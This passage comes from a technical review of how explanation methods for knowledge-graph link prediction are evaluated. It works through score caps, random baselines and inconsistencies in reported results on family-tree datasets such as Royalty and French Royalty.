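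Kelpie avoids retraining the whole model for every set by adding a new entity to the trained model, giving it copies of an existing entity's triples, and training only the new entity's vector. Rossi and colleagues call the new entity a mimic.

To test whether Maria's parent link is necessary for the grandparent prediction, Kelpie creates two stand-ins for Maria. One has copies of all her training triples, and the other has copies of all except the parent link. The relevance of the removed set X is the difference in how they rank the predicted object:

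$$\text{relevance}(X) = \text{rank}(h'_{-X}) - \text{rank}(h')$$

Here h′ is the complete stand-in and h′₋X is the one without X. If the complete stand-in ranks Johann Georg first and the one without X ranks him seventh, the relevance is 6. Kelpie compares two stand-ins rather than a stand-in and the original Maria because a newly trained vector can behave a little differently from the original even when it is trained on the same facts.

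The result is still an estimate. Kelpie leaves Leopold's vector unchanged, for example, even though it was trained while his link to Maria was in the graph. Retraining the full model without that link could change his vector too.

Kelpie can also look for sufficient explanations. It picks random entities for which the model does not predict Johann Georg as a grandparent, gives their stand-ins copies of some of Maria's facts, and measures how far Johann Georg rises in the ranking. Maria's parent link counts as sufficient if adding (Louis XIV, parent, Leopold) and similar links for other people makes Johann Georg the top answer for nearly all of them. Each person's score is the improvement in rank divided by the largest possible improvement, and Rossi and colleagues accept an explanation if the average score is at least 0.9.

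To limit the search, Rossi and colleagues keep only the 20 most promising facts and allow explanations of up to four, which still leaves 6,195 possible sets. Kelpie scores the single facts first, then tries larger sets in order of the average relevance of their members. It stops at the first set that passes a threshold, or returns the best set found if none passes. For necessary explanations, Rossi and colleagues recommend a threshold of a five-rank fall.

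Kelpie selects promising facts by measuring the shortest path from the other entity in the fact to the predicted object. Maria's parent link does well because Leopold's parent link connects him directly to Johann Georg. Kelpie therefore uses Leopold's parent link, the rest of the known path, to select a candidate, but cannot return that link because a stand-in for Maria only has copies of Maria's triples.

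When the query asks for the grandchild instead, as in (?, grandparent, Johann Georg), Kelpie considers only Johann Georg's facts and could return Leopold's parent link. Running both queries and merging the explanations could recover the whole grandparent path. But the merged links would explain two different rankings, and Kelpie would not have tested whether they matter together.

Kelpie++, described in *Explanation of Link Predictions on Knowledge Graphs via Levelwise Filtering* (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, 2024), changes Kelpie's filter and search. The paper starts with cases where two facts are equally close to the answer but not equally relevant. For example, if the prediction is Obama's nationality, Honolulu and Obamacare may both be one link away from the United States. Kelpie++ ranks Honolulu higher because it shares more classes with the United States, such as being a place.

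The filter in Kelpie++ would help little in a family graph. It sets the length of each step in a path to 1 minus the similarity of two entities' classes. If everyone in the graph belongs only to the class of people, every length is zero and the filter cannot rank any fact above another.

Kelpie++ also groups similar triples and tests each group as a unit, which reduces the number of candidates. For an actor's predicted nationality, Kelpie returned three productions, while Kelpie++ with its coarsest grouping returned a group of six films and a group with one television series. Barile and colleagues consider the longer answer richer and still easy to understand. On one dataset with the model ComplEx, the coarsest grouping cut the number of relevance calculations for necessary explanations from 3,882 to 1,515. Removing those explanations lowered MRR by 0.510, slightly more than the 0.499 without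 grouping. For sufficient explanations, grouping made the results worse, reducing the gain in MRR from 0.519 to 0.463.

Grouping can lower accuracy when explanations are compared with a known path. Leopold and Anna are both people and both Maria's parents, so the coarsest version would put (Maria, parent, Leopold) and (Maria, parent, Anna) in one group and return both. The finest version also looks at the neighbours' own links, so it could separate Leopold from Anna if the graph included his parents but not hers. Leopold's parent link would then be used in the grouping, but Barile and colleagues discard groups that do not contain the subject, so Kelpie++ still could not return that link.

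### Learned rules and whole paths

The AnyBURL explainer does not examine the embedding model at all. It uses AnyBURL, the rule-learning program that Meilicke and colleagues restricted for their baseline. AnyBURL gives each rule a confidence, which for the grandparent rule is

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{matches of the "if" part where the "then" part is true}}{\text{all matches of the "if" part}}$$

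To explain a prediction, the program finds rules that would produce it, then selects a triple from the graph based on the confidence of the rule that uses it. According to Lonardi and colleagues, it returns one triple containing either the predicted subject or the predicted object. It could return Maria's parent link or Leopold's, but not both, even if the rule it used needs both.

In a graph built with written rules, this method has an advantage that doesn't depend on the embedding model. In Royalty-30k, for example, AnyBURL should find the grandparent rule with a confidence close to 1. The explainer would then point to a parent link even if the model relied on something else.

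Some methods return a complete path. Rossi and colleagues describe one, CrossE, that looks for paths between the subject and object that also connect many other pairs with the same relation. It uses the model only to filter out entities and relations whose vectors are too different from those in the prediction. Two parent links connect every grandparent pair whose link came from the rule, so this kind of search should find the right path easily. It would do so for almost any model, provided the path passed the filter.

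*KGExplainer* (2024) presents a method that returns a connected piece of the graph, and tests it on several datasets, including one of blood relationships. According to Lonardi and colleagues, the method trains a graph neural network to imitate the embedding model and retrains only the vectors near the prediction. This allows long explanations, but the fixed vectors still contain information from the rest of the graph, so the explanation isn't really sufficient by itself. Kumar-Singh and colleagues' method, LinkLogic, can also return paths.

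### How the search space caps the score

Tests with known explanations often compare two sets of triples by Jaccard similarity, the number of triples in both sets divided by the number in either. Suppose the known path has n triples and a method can return at most c of them together. The shared triples number at most c, and the combined set has at least n, so

$$J \le \frac{c}{n}$$

The grandparent path has n = 2, so a method that returns one triple can reach at most 1/2. The same limit applies to a method that returns several of Maria's triples, because Leopold's parent link is not among them.

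Adding Johann Georg's father, Franz, gives a path of three parent links from Maria to her great-grandfather. Its middle triple, (Leopold, parent, Johann Georg), contains neither Maria nor Franz. The caps are as follows:

| Method | Triples returned | Where it can look | Cap for grandparent | Cap for great-grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer and ExplaiNE on an RGCN | chosen by the user | links within the network's reach | 1 | 1 with two layers, 2/3 with one |
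| Data Poisoning, direct version | fixed, usually 1 | the subject's triples | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| CRIAGE | 1 | mainly triples with the same object | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| AnyBURL explainer | 1 | triples with the subject or object | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Kelpie | up to 4 | the subject's triples | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Kelpie++ | groups of triples | the subject's triples | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The caps for Kelpie and Kelpie++ apply when the ancestor is the entity to be predicted. For the RGCN, the number of layers matters because a one-layer network computes Maria's and Franz's vectors from their immediate neighbours only. That calculation does not use the middle link, although the link may have influenced the weights during training.

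These are best cases, and returning extra triples lowers the limit. If a method returns m triples and c of them are on a path of n triples, the similarity is c/(n + m − c). Kelpie reaches its limit of 1/2 only if it returns Maria's parent link alone. If it also returns three other facts, it scores 1/5. In a test by Lonardi and colleagues on 50 predictions from a Freebase dataset, Kelpie's explanations averaged 3.92 triples. GNNExplainer has the same problem when k is set to 4, where it can score at most 2/4 on a two-link path.

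An average score can hide these differences. If Kelpie returned only Maria's parent link every time, it would average 0.5 despite making no mistakes within its search space. GNNExplainer would get the same average if it returned both correct links for half the predictions and two wrong ones for the other half.

Caps can be even lower when the known explanation is a single triple. For example, the known explanation of (Leopold, spouse, Anna) is (Anna, spouse, Leopold). Lonardi and colleagues describe the direct version of Data Poisoning as considering only triples with Leopold as the subject, and CRIAGE as considering only triples with Anna as the object. If so, neither method can return the reversed triple, and the cap is zero. Rossi and colleagues describe both search spaces more broadly, in a way that lets both methods return it. Every known explanation in Royalty-20k is a reversed link,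 so both methods would score zero there under the first description but could score higher under the second.

The score a method could get by guessing also matters. GRainsaCK includes baselines that pick random triples containing the subject, relation or object of the prediction. If Maria's two parent links are her only training triples, picking one of them at random is right half the time and scores 1/4 on average. Kelpie can score at most 1/2 on such a graph, so a score of 0.3 would be little better than chance.

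A cap is not necessarily a flaw in the method. Rossi and colleagues define an explanation as the smallest set of the subject's facts that made the prediction possible, and Maria's parent link may meet that definition. Comparing that link with the whole path tests it against a different definition. Lonardi and colleagues argue that the definition of an explanation should not depend on the restrictions of any particular algorithm. In their example, a path runs from Paris to Île-de-France, then to France, then to Europe. The whole path is enough to place Paris in Europe, but a method that transfers facts from Paris to other entities can return only the first step.

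Allowing more than one triple per explanation may not help much in practice. In the paper's test on the 50 predictions, removing Kelpie's explanations and retraining moved 28% of the correct answers out of first place. With Kelpie limited to one triple, the figure was 22%, a difference of three predictions.

### FRUNI and FTREE

The caps follow from how the methods work, so one can calculate them without running anything. An experiment is still needed to find out whether a method that can return a distant link does so when the prediction depends on it. Martin, Besold and Kumari (2023) built the two datasets in *FRUNI and FTREE Synthetic Knowledge Graphs for Evaluating Explainability* to test whether explanation methods can identify predictions that rely on indirectly connected links.

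According to Barile and colleagues, FRUNI models relationships among university students and FTREE models family trees. Both come from a configurable generator with hand-written rules, some as logical clauses and others as Python code. No users rated the known explanations, and GRainsaCK treats them all as useful because the rules are supposed to capture the domain accurately.

According to the abstract of Martin and colleagues' workshop paper, users can control the amount of noise and the size of the dataset, among other things. The abstract does not list the rules or explain what the noise consists of. The kind of noise affects how to interpret a result, because adding irrelevant links gives a method more wrong answers to choose from, while deleting links can remove part of the known explanation. A method that failed after links were deleted might have had no chance of returning the full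 path.

Martin and colleagues tested four recent explanation methods on the datasets, but the abstract includes neither their names nor any scores. Two of the three researchers later worked with Lonardi on the comparison of Kelpie, Data Poisoning, CRIAGE and the AnyBURL explainer, so those are a reasonable guess at the four methods.

It also leaves open what counts as an indirectly connected link. If the term means a triple that does not contain the predicted subject, a grandparent link is enough to show that Kelpie misses such triples. If it means a triple that contains neither the subject nor the object, the test needs a longer rule, such as the one for great-grandparents. Kelpie, CRIAGE and the AnyBURL explainer cannot return the middle link of that rule, so running them would only confirm this limit. GNNExplainer on a two-layer network could return the link, so a failure would have some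 other cause, such as a poor mask or a model that never used the path.

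## Scoring a returned explanation against the known path

How far a method falls below its cap depends partly on how many wrong triples it returns, and many methods don't fix that number. Explainers for graph networks give each part of the graph an importance score, and researchers can then keep the parts that score above a threshold as the explanation (Tortorella, 2025). With the same scores, a lower threshold gives a longer explanation.

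### Precision, recall, F1 and Jaccard similarity

Let R be the set of triples a method returns and K the known explanation. R ∩ K contains the triples in both sets, R ∪ K contains the triples in either, and vertical bars stand for the number of triples in a set. The four usual scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|R \cap K|}{|R|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|R \cap K|}{|K|}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,|R \cap K|}{|R| + |K|} \qquad J = \frac{|R \cap K|}{|R \cup K|}$$

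Precision is the share of returned triples that are correct, and recall is the share of correct triples that the method returned. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is closer to the lower one. J is the Jaccard similarity.

Suppose a method explains (Maria, grandparent, Johann Georg) with both parent links and thirteen other triples. Its precision is 2/15, or 0.133, and its recall is 1. Its F1 is 4/17, or 0.235, and its Jaccard similarity is 2/15. A second method returns only (Maria, parent, Leopold). Its precision is 1, recall 1/2, F1 2/3, and Jaccard similarity 1/2.

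The first method has higher recall, and the second scores better on every other measure. It isn't obvious which explanation is more useful. The first contains the whole reason, but the reader must find it among fifteen triples. A reader given the second sees only half the reason, with no sign that anything is missing.

All four scores treat every wrong triple alike. Halliwell and colleagues give an example in which ExplaiNE had to explain why Albert III, Count of Everstein, has spouse Richeza of Poland. The known explanation is the reversed link, but ExplaiNE returned Richeza's marriage to Alfonso VIII of Leon and Castile. This answer has the right woman and relation but the wrong husband, and it scores zero, the same as a link that involves neither Albert nor Richeza.

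According to a catalogue of evaluation methods from the German AI research centre DFKI, researchers typically compare explanations with known answers to measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

### What a random guess would score

Suppose a method searches a neighbourhood of 20 triples, two of which are correct, and picks some at random. Its expected precision is 0.1 however many it picks, and its expected recall is the fraction of the neighbourhood it returns. With 15 picks, the chance of getting both correct triples is (15 × 14)/(20 × 19), or 0.553, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 2/15. The chance of getting exactly one is 0.395, which gives a similarity of 1/16. The expected Jaccard similarity is 0.553 × 0.133 + 0.395 × 0.0625, or 0.098.

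| Explanation of a grandparent link | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct triples and 13 others | 0.133 | 1 | 0.235 | 0.133 |
| One correct triple alone | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 15 random triples out of 20 | 0.100 | 0.750 | 0.176 | 0.098 |
| 1 random triple out of 20 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.067 | 0.050 |
| All 20 triples | 0.100 | 1 | 0.182 | 0.100 |
| 15 random triples out of 200 | 0.010 | 0.075 | 0.018 | 0.009 |

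A method that always returns 15 triples, including both links, has a Jaccard similarity of 0.133. In a neighbourhood of 20 triples, that is only slightly better than returning everything, but in a neighbourhood of 200 it is about 14 times what guessing would give. The score therefore means little without the size of the neighbourhood, and it should be compared with a guess that returns the same number of triples.

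Kang, Lijffijt and De Bie made a comparison of this kind in *ExplaiNE* (2019), which introduced the method of that name. For each user, they took the film their model recommended most strongly and the five films the user had watched that best explained the recommendation. Gandon, Halliwell and Lecue describe the score in *Evaluation d'explications pour la prédiction de liens dans les graphes de connaissances* as the average Jaccard similarity between the genres of the recommended film and those of the five films. Kang and colleagues then drew 50 random sets of five from the films each user had watched, and checked how often the random averages matched ExplaiNE's. Sharing a genre is a much looser standard than following a rule, but the comparison shows how much of the similarity comes from a user's general taste.

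### The Royalty scores of 2021

Halliwell and colleagues ran GNNExplainer, which learns a mask over the links, and ExplaiNE, which uses derivatives, on both Royalty datasets. They say nobody had yet tested GNNExplainer on link prediction in knowledge graphs, so these are early results. P is precision, R is recall and J is Jaccard similarity.

| | GNNExplainer P | R | F1 | J | ExplaiNE P | R | F1 | J |
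|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse (both datasets) | 0.656 | 1.0 | 0.792 | 0.328 | 0.754 | 0.571 | 0.650 | 0.388 |
| Successor | 0.182 | 1.0 | 0.307 | 0.178 | 0.319 | 0.317 | 0.318 | 0.314 |
| Predecessor | 0.182 | 1.0 | 0.308 | 0.178 | 0.368 | 0.365 | 0.366 | 0.363 |
| Grandparent | 0.067 | 1.0 | 0.125 | 0.133 | 0.101 | 0.135 | 0.115 | 0.135 |
| Royalty-20k, all | 0.277 | 1.0 | 0.433 | 0.184 | 0.397 | 0.577 | 0.470 | 0.274 |
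| Royalty-30k, all | 0.261 | 1.0 | 0.414 | 0.174 | 0.363 | 0.412 | 0.386 | 0.216 |

GNNExplainer's recall of 1.0 means that its explanations always contained the known one. Halliwell and colleagues point out that a method could achieve this by returning the entire graph. GNNExplainer returned only part of the graph, but its explanations contained up to 20 triples on average, many of them wrong. *Evaluating Link Prediction Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives a similar example from a synthetic graph with known explanations, in which GNNExplainer marked most of the computation graph as important. Two of the other three methods explained the same prediction well.

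The perfect recall also implies that the reversed link was always present in the graph GNNExplainer searched, since a method can't return a triple that isn't there. If the RGCN made its predictions from the same graph, the answers to the spouse and succession questions had leaked.

Both methods score much lower on grandparents than on spouses, with Jaccard similarities of 0.133 for GNNExplainer and 0.135 for ExplaiNE. Halliwell and colleagues link ExplaiNE's lower scores to the larger explanations it has to predict. Explanation size can't fully account for GNNExplainer's low scores, because it scored only 0.178 on successions, where the known explanation is a single triple.

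The spouse scores may be high for a reason unrelated to rules. Halliwell and colleagues probably trained a separate network for each relation and another for the full set. The spouse scores are identical to three decimals in both datasets, even though the other relations differ, which would be very unlikely if the network had trained on each whole dataset. ExplaiNE's recall on all of Royalty-20k is also higher than its recall on any of the three relations, so it can't be an average of them.

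If so, the spouse network's data contained only marriages. The 7,526 spouse triples connect 6,114 people, an average of about 1.2 spouses each. For a couple who each married once, the reversed link is the only other triple that mentions either of them, so a random guess among their links would find it. The grandparent network's data also had to include parent links, which gave both methods many more wrong links to choose from. Some of the drop in scores on grandparents could come from this larger neighbourhood. A random baseline for each relation would have separated this effect from the difficulty of following a chain.

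The two grandparent scores are almost equal, but the methods failed in different ways. GNNExplainer always returned both parent links, but its Jaccard similarity of 0.133 corresponds to about 15 triples per explanation. ExplaiNE usually returned neither link. Finding at least one of the two gives a recall of at least 0.5, so an average recall of 0.135 means it found a correct link for at most 27% of the predictions.

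### Whether F1 is unsuitable

ExplaiNE has the higher Jaccard similarity in every row, but GNNExplainer has the higher F1 on spouses, grandparents and the full Royalty-30k dataset. Halliwell and colleagues attribute this to GNNExplainer's high recall and conclude that F1 is not appropriate for the task.

For a single explanation, however, the two scores can't disagree about which method did better. Adding |R| and |K| counts the shared triples twice, so |R| + |K| equals |R ∪ K| + |R ∩ K|. Substituting this into the formula for F1 and dividing the top and bottom by |R ∪ K| gives

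$$F_1 = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

F1 rises whenever Jaccard similarity (J) rises. In the example with fifteen triples, J is 2/15 and F1 is 4/17, and in the example with one triple, J is 1/2 and F1 is 2/3. Both scores penalise extra triples, and if F1 ranks an oversized explanation too high, J does too.

Average F1 and average Jaccard similarity can rank methods differently, though. Suppose two methods each explain 100 spouse links. The first returns one triple every time and is right 55 times, so it averages 0.55 on both measures. The second always returns the right triple along with one wrong one, so it averages 0.5 on Jaccard similarity but 0.667 on F1. The rankings differ because F1 is higher than Jaccard similarity for partly correct explanations, while the two are equal at 0 and 1.

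GNNExplainer resembles the second method because it always includes the right answer among others, while ExplaiNE is more often completely wrong. It is therefore unsurprising that the two measures rank them in opposite orders, and this doesn't show that either measure is faulty. Researchers have to decide whether explanations that are always partly right are better than ones that are perfect half the time.

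The way Halliwell and colleagues calculated F1 also favours GNNExplainer. Apart from rounding, each F1 in their results can be calculated from the precision and recall beside it, so they seem to have combined the two averages instead of averaging the F1 of each prediction. Combining the averages never gives a lower figure and can give a higher one. If a method returns the right spouse link alone half the time and with nine wrong triples the other half, its average precision is 0.55 and its recall is 1, which combine to an F1 of 0.71, while the average of the separate F1 scores is 0.59.

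### Scores that do not fit together

Averaging can explain the reversal, but not all of the published numbers. The known explanation of a spouse link is one triple. If a method returns n triples including the right one, its precision and Jaccard similarity are both 1/n, and if the method misses it, both are zero. The two averages should therefore be equal, but GNNExplainer's published averages are 0.656 and 0.328.

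Precision and Jaccard similarity should also be equal for GNNExplainer on grandparents, because with perfect recall R ∪ K is R and the two formulas are identical. But its precision there is 0.067, half its Jaccard similarity of 0.133, whereas for spouses the precision was double the similarity.

One possible cause is that Halliwell and colleagues averaged one score over predictions and pooled the other, adding up the counts for all predictions before dividing. Suppose a method returns one triple for one spouse link and nine for another, with the right triple in both. Its average precision is 0.556, but its pooled precision is 0.2. When recall is perfect and every known explanation has the same size, the average is never lower than the pooled figure. The spouse scores would then require averaged precision and pooled Jaccard similarity, but the grandparent scores would require the opposite,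 so no single choice fits both.

For grandparents, the precision appears to be the figure that is wrong. If GNNExplainer returned at most 20 triples on average, always including both correct ones, its precision should be at least 2/20, or 0.1, whether averaged or pooled. ExplaiNE's grandparent precision of 0.101 is also too low, because it is below the Jaccard similarity, which can't exceed precision since R ∪ K is at least as large as R. Doubling both precisions would remove both contradictions and make GNNExplainer's match its Jaccard similarity apart from rounding. Precision would be halved if someone had counted a complete two-triple explanation as one hit.

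Halving the spouse precisions does not work, because it would fix GNNExplainer's but reduce ExplaiNE's to 0.377, below its Jaccard similarity of 0.388. ExplaiNE's spouse precision is also higher than its recall. With only one correct triple to find, this is possible only if ExplaiNE sometimes returned nothing. Counting the precision of an empty explanation as 1 would make ExplaiNE's three scores compatible, with about 37% of its explanations empty. This cannot account for GNNExplainer's scores, because its perfect recall means that it never returned an empty explanation.

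It is also unclear how many triples ExplaiNE returned. Gandon and colleagues write that the method assumes one can explain a prediction by selecting one of its neighbours. The succession scores fit that assumption, but the grandparent scores do not. For succession, precision, recall and Jaccard similarity are nearly equal, as they would be if the returned and known explanations always had one triple each. For grandparent, returning one triple when the known explanation has two would make recall half the precision, yet the published recall is higher than the precision.

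Halliwell and colleagues do not say how they took the averages, so the factor of two remains unexplained. Halliwell's thesis summary defines the score as the Jaccard similarity between the returned and known explanations but does not mention averages. The abstract of the longer paper on the same datasets, *Linked Data Ground Truth for Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Explanations*, mentions only "a scoring metric".

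ExplaiNE still scores higher than GNNExplainer on both precision and Jaccard similarity in every row, although its lead of 0.002 on grandparents is too small to mean much without the number of predictions or a measure of spread. The abstract of a follow-up, *Impact of Injecting Ground Truth Explanations on Relational Graph Convolutional Networks*, concludes from the benchmark results that explanation methods had difficulty. That conclusion seems safe for grandparents, because even the doubled precisions are only about 0.13 and 0.2. For spouses, the figures contradict each other and are consistent with anything from poor to fairly good performance.

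### Fixing the size and adding a baseline

Much of this confusion would disappear if researchers reported the average number of triples returned, whether they averaged or pooled each score, and the score of a random guess. *A Simplified Benchmark for Ambiguous Explanations of Knowledge Graph Link Prediction*, the 2022 paper on French royalty by Halliwell, Gandon and Lecue, reports neither explanation sizes nor a random baseline.

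Other studies have done better on some of these points. Kumar-Singh and colleagues report the number of paths per explanation for 1,300 explanations of true, false and nonsensical statements. They also compare LinkLogic with a simple heuristic that keeps every path above a plausibility threshold of 0.90 or 0.95, a more demanding baseline than guessing. Lonardi and colleagues report the average size of Kelpie's explanations, and the GRainsaCK library of Barile and colleagues includes random baselines. In GRainsaCK's known-explanation datasets, each explanation has a single mark of 1 (very useful), 0 (neutral) or −1 (useless or misleading). Because the mark applies to the whole explanation, it doesn't separate missing triples from superfluous ones.

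*B-cos GNNs* (2026) fixes the size of the returned explanation. Its main score, Jaccard@k, compares the known explanation, which has k parts, with the k highest-scoring parts of the graph. The paper applies it to nodes, but it works equally well for triples. For a grandparent link, k is 2, so a method scores 0, 1/3 or 1 depending on how many of the two parent links are in its top two. Precision, recall and F1 are then equal, and GNNExplainer could no longer get perfect recall by returning fifteen triples.

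The paper also reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, but describes Jaccard@k as more discriminating. Suppose a method ranks 200 triples and puts the two parent links 14th and 15th. Its AUROC is 0.93 because the links rank above 185 of the 198 wrong triples, but its Jaccard@k is zero.

Fixing k this way uses information from the answer key, since someone explaining a real prediction would not know how many triples to ask for. It also leaves open the choice between F1 and Jaccard similarity, which can rank methods differently. A method that always finds exactly one of the two parent links averages 0.5 on F1 and 0.33 on Jaccard similarity. A method that finds both links for 40% of predictions and neither for the rest averages 0.4 on both measures.

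*RAW-Explainer* (2025) gives each method the same budget of links, so it doesn't need a known explanation to choose a size. The researchers pass the links each method selects back to the network to see whether the network can still predict the right entity, then repeat the test with other budgets to see whether the ranking of the methods changes. The network may behave oddly on graphs much smaller than its training graph, but this applies to every method. Researchers could run the same check in tests with known explanations by scoring each method at one, two, five and fifteen triples and seeing whether the same method still scores best.

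## Facts with several correct explanations

So far, each score has compared a method's explanation with a single known one, but a family link often has several good justifications. Suppose the Mozart graph includes a third child, Karl, and a model predicts (Maria, sibling, Wolfgang). As long as nobody in the family had children with two partners, any of these pairs is enough to justify the prediction:

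- through their mother: (Maria, parent, Anna) and (Wolfgang, parent, Anna)
- through their father: (Maria, parent, Leopold) and (Wolfgang, parent, Leopold)
- through a third sibling: (Maria, sibling, Karl) and (Karl, sibling, Wolfgang)

If the answer key lists only the pair through their mother, a method that returns the pair through their father gets a Jaccard similarity of zero, the same as a method that returns irrelevant triples. Merging the three pairs into one answer doesn't help much, because the father's pair would then share two of six triples with the key and score 1/3, even though it fully explains the link. To score 1, a method would have to return all three pairs, giving three explanations of the same link.

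### The French Royalty dataset

The Royalty datasets avoid this problem by allowing one explanation per fact. For the French Royalty dataset, Halliwell and colleagues instead recorded every explanation their rules could produce. They took the families from DBpedia, a public database of facts extracted from Wikipedia, and wrote rules for six relations:

| Relation | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
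| spouse | 3 |
| brother | 7 |
| sister | 7 |
| grandparent | 6 |
| child | 9 |
| parent | 9 |

Each rule gives one kind of explanation. A particular link may have fewer kinds if the graph lacks the necessary triples, or several explanations of the same kind if, for example, Maria and Wolfgang have more than one other sibling.

Some of the rules are logical derivations, which always hold. Others are what Halliwell and colleagues call partial explanations, which need extra information, such as someone's gender, to be certain. If Maria and Wolfgang have the same mother, Maria could be his sister or his brother. The reasoner therefore uses partial rules only to explain facts already in the graph, never to add new ones. This keeps false triples out of the data, but it also means a method can return a known explanation in full without proving the link.

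FrenchRoyalty-200k is much smaller than its name suggests. Barile and colleagues, who include it in their GRainsaCK library as FR200K, report 2,125 entities and 12,357 triples, so each person is the subject of about six triples on average. With 200,000 triples, the average would be 94, which is hard to believe for six family relations. The larger number may include the triples stored as explanations, which would be about 15 per fact, or the library may contain only part of the original data.

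Halliwell and colleagues surveyed 42 people of 11 nationalities, some with a background in computer science. For each relation, respondents scored how intuitive they found each possible explanation. The researchers averaged the scores, scaled them to run from 0 to 1, and rounded them to the nearest tenth.

A rating applies to a rule, so every explanation through a shared mother gets the same rating, whoever the people are. Averaging also hides disagreement. A rating of 0.5 could mean that everyone found the explanation middling, or that half the respondents found it obvious and half found it baffling.

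### Scores for several known explanations

The simplest of the proposed scores compares the returned set R with each known explanation K₁, …, K_m separately and keeps the best match:

$$J_{\max} = \max_i \frac{|R \cap K_i|}{|R \cup K_i|}$$

This is the max-Jaccard score. The father's pair now scores 1, and so do the other two pairs.

Max-Jaccard ignores the ratings, so Halliwell, Gandon and Lecue (2021), in *User Scored Evaluation of Non-Unique Explanations*, also proposed scores that use them as weights. They adapted generalised precision and recall, which Kekäläinen and Järvelin had developed in 2002 for search results that are relevant to different degrees. Let w(t) be the rating of the explanation that triple t belongs to, or 0 if t belongs to none, and let K be all the triples in any known explanation. The original definitions then become

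$$gP = \frac{\sum_{t \in R} w(t)}{|R|} \qquad gR = \frac{\sum_{t \in R} w(t)}{\sum_{t \in K} w(t)}$$

and generalised F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The shorter paper of 2022 describes the adaptation only in words, so the version used for the published results may differ.

Suppose people rate each explanation through a parent 0.9 and the one through Karl 0.6 (these ratings are invented). The ratings of the six triples then add up to 4.8.

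| Returned triples | Max-Jaccard | gP | gR | gF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both links to Leopold | 1 | 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.529 |
| Both links through Karl | 1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.353 |
| Maria's link to Anna and Wolfgang's link to Leopold | 0.333 | 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.529 |
| All six triples | 0.333 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.889 |

The explanations through Leopold and Karl receive different ratings, although max-Jaccard scores them equally. But the generalised scores don't account for whether the returned triples belong to the same explanation. Maria's link to Anna and Wolfgang's link to Leopold don't show that Maria and Wolfgang are siblings unless the reader also knows that Anna and Leopold had their children together. Under these definitions, this mixed pair still scores as well as the complete explanation through Leopold.

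The published results suggest that Halliwell and colleagues calculated recall differently. For grandparent links, each of the two methods they tested has the same generalised precision and recall to three decimals. Under the formulas above, this would normally require the number of triples each method returned to equal the sum of the ratings of all the correct triples, which would be an odd coincidence. The scores would also match if they divided by the size of one known explanation and both methods returned that number of triples. The recall of the explanation through Leopold would then be 0.9, and leaving out the other two reasons would not lower it.

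### Results on French royalty

Halliwell and colleagues trained one RGCN on all six relations, with an accuracy of 0.81, and used GNNExplainer and ExplaiNE to explain its predictions. They report these averages:

| | GNNExplainer gP | gR | gF1 | Max-J | ExplaiNE gP | gR | gF1 | Max-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 0.071 | 0.106 | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.138 | 0.221 | 0.165 | 0.133 |
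| Brother | 0.174 | 0.192 | 0.180 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.263 | 0.253 | 0.270 |
| Sister | 0.117 | 0.142 | 0.126 | 0.151 | 0.194 | 0.214 | 0.200 | 0.237 |
| Grandparent | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.102 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.145 |
| Child | 0.109 | 0.125 | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.166 | 0.207 | 0.180 | 0.187 |
| Parent | 0.091 | 0.102 | 0.095 | 0.120 | 0.182 | 0.222 | 0.195 | 0.225 |
| All | 0.110 | 0.121 | 0.114 | 0.110 | 0.173 | 0.200 | 0.182 | 0.174 |

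ExplaiNE does better than the other method on every relation and every score. On the earlier Royalty datasets, which method did better depended on the score.

Spouse links had by far the highest Jaccard similarities on the earlier datasets, but here they have the lowest, even though a spouse link now has up to three kinds of correct explanation. This supports the suspicion that the earlier spouse network was given only marriages. The families and rules also differ, so the comparison isn't decisive.

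All of these scores are low, and guessing might not do much worse. Accepting several explanations raises the score expected from guessing. If a method picks two triples at random from a neighbourhood of 20, its expected Jaccard similarity is 0.068 when there is one correct pair. When there are three separate correct pairs, its expected max-Jaccard is 0.184, slightly above ExplaiNE's overall 0.174. The real neighbourhoods may be much larger, in which case guessing would score lower.

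Ratings also affect the results. GNNExplainer's generalised precision on parent links is 0.091, below its max-Jaccard of 0.120. Ordinary precision can't be lower than Jaccard similarity, so the difference must come from correct triples with ratings below 1. Halliwell and colleagues examined the errors and found that both methods tended to return explanations with the most common rating instead of the highest. A method that ignored intuitiveness would probably do the same, since it would most often pick the kinds of explanation that are most common in the graph.

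### What a rating measures

Halliwell points out that, without ratings, a method could get the highest possible score for an explanation that matches the answer key exactly but that people find strange. A practitioner might then think the method is a good one. Ratings lower the scores of such explanations, which helps if the aim is to find explanations that people will readily understand.

But the respondents rated rules of kinship, so their answers would have been the same for any model. Suppose the network predicted that Maria and Wolfgang are siblings mainly because of Karl. A faithful method would return the links through Karl and have a generalised precision of 0.6, while a method that ignored the network and always returned a shared parent would score 0.9. The ratings measure plausibility, so here they would favour the unfaithful explanation.

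Even without ratings, accepting several answers makes a match weaker evidence of faithfulness. If the network relied on the links to Anna and the method returned the links to Leopold, max-Jaccard would be 1 because the links to Leopold also explain the fact, although they don't explain the prediction.

Low scores are ambiguous too. Halliwell asks whether a bad explanation means that the method is flawed or that the network's vectors don't capture enough information. *Impact of Injecting Ground Truth Explanations on Relational Graph Convolutional Networks* later trained the RGCN with a penalty for entity vectors that were far from the vectors of the entities in their known explanations. Existing explanation methods then scored higher, but the network's predictions got worse. Since the change was in the network, a low score can't by itself be blamed on the method.

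### KGExplainer's survey on family links

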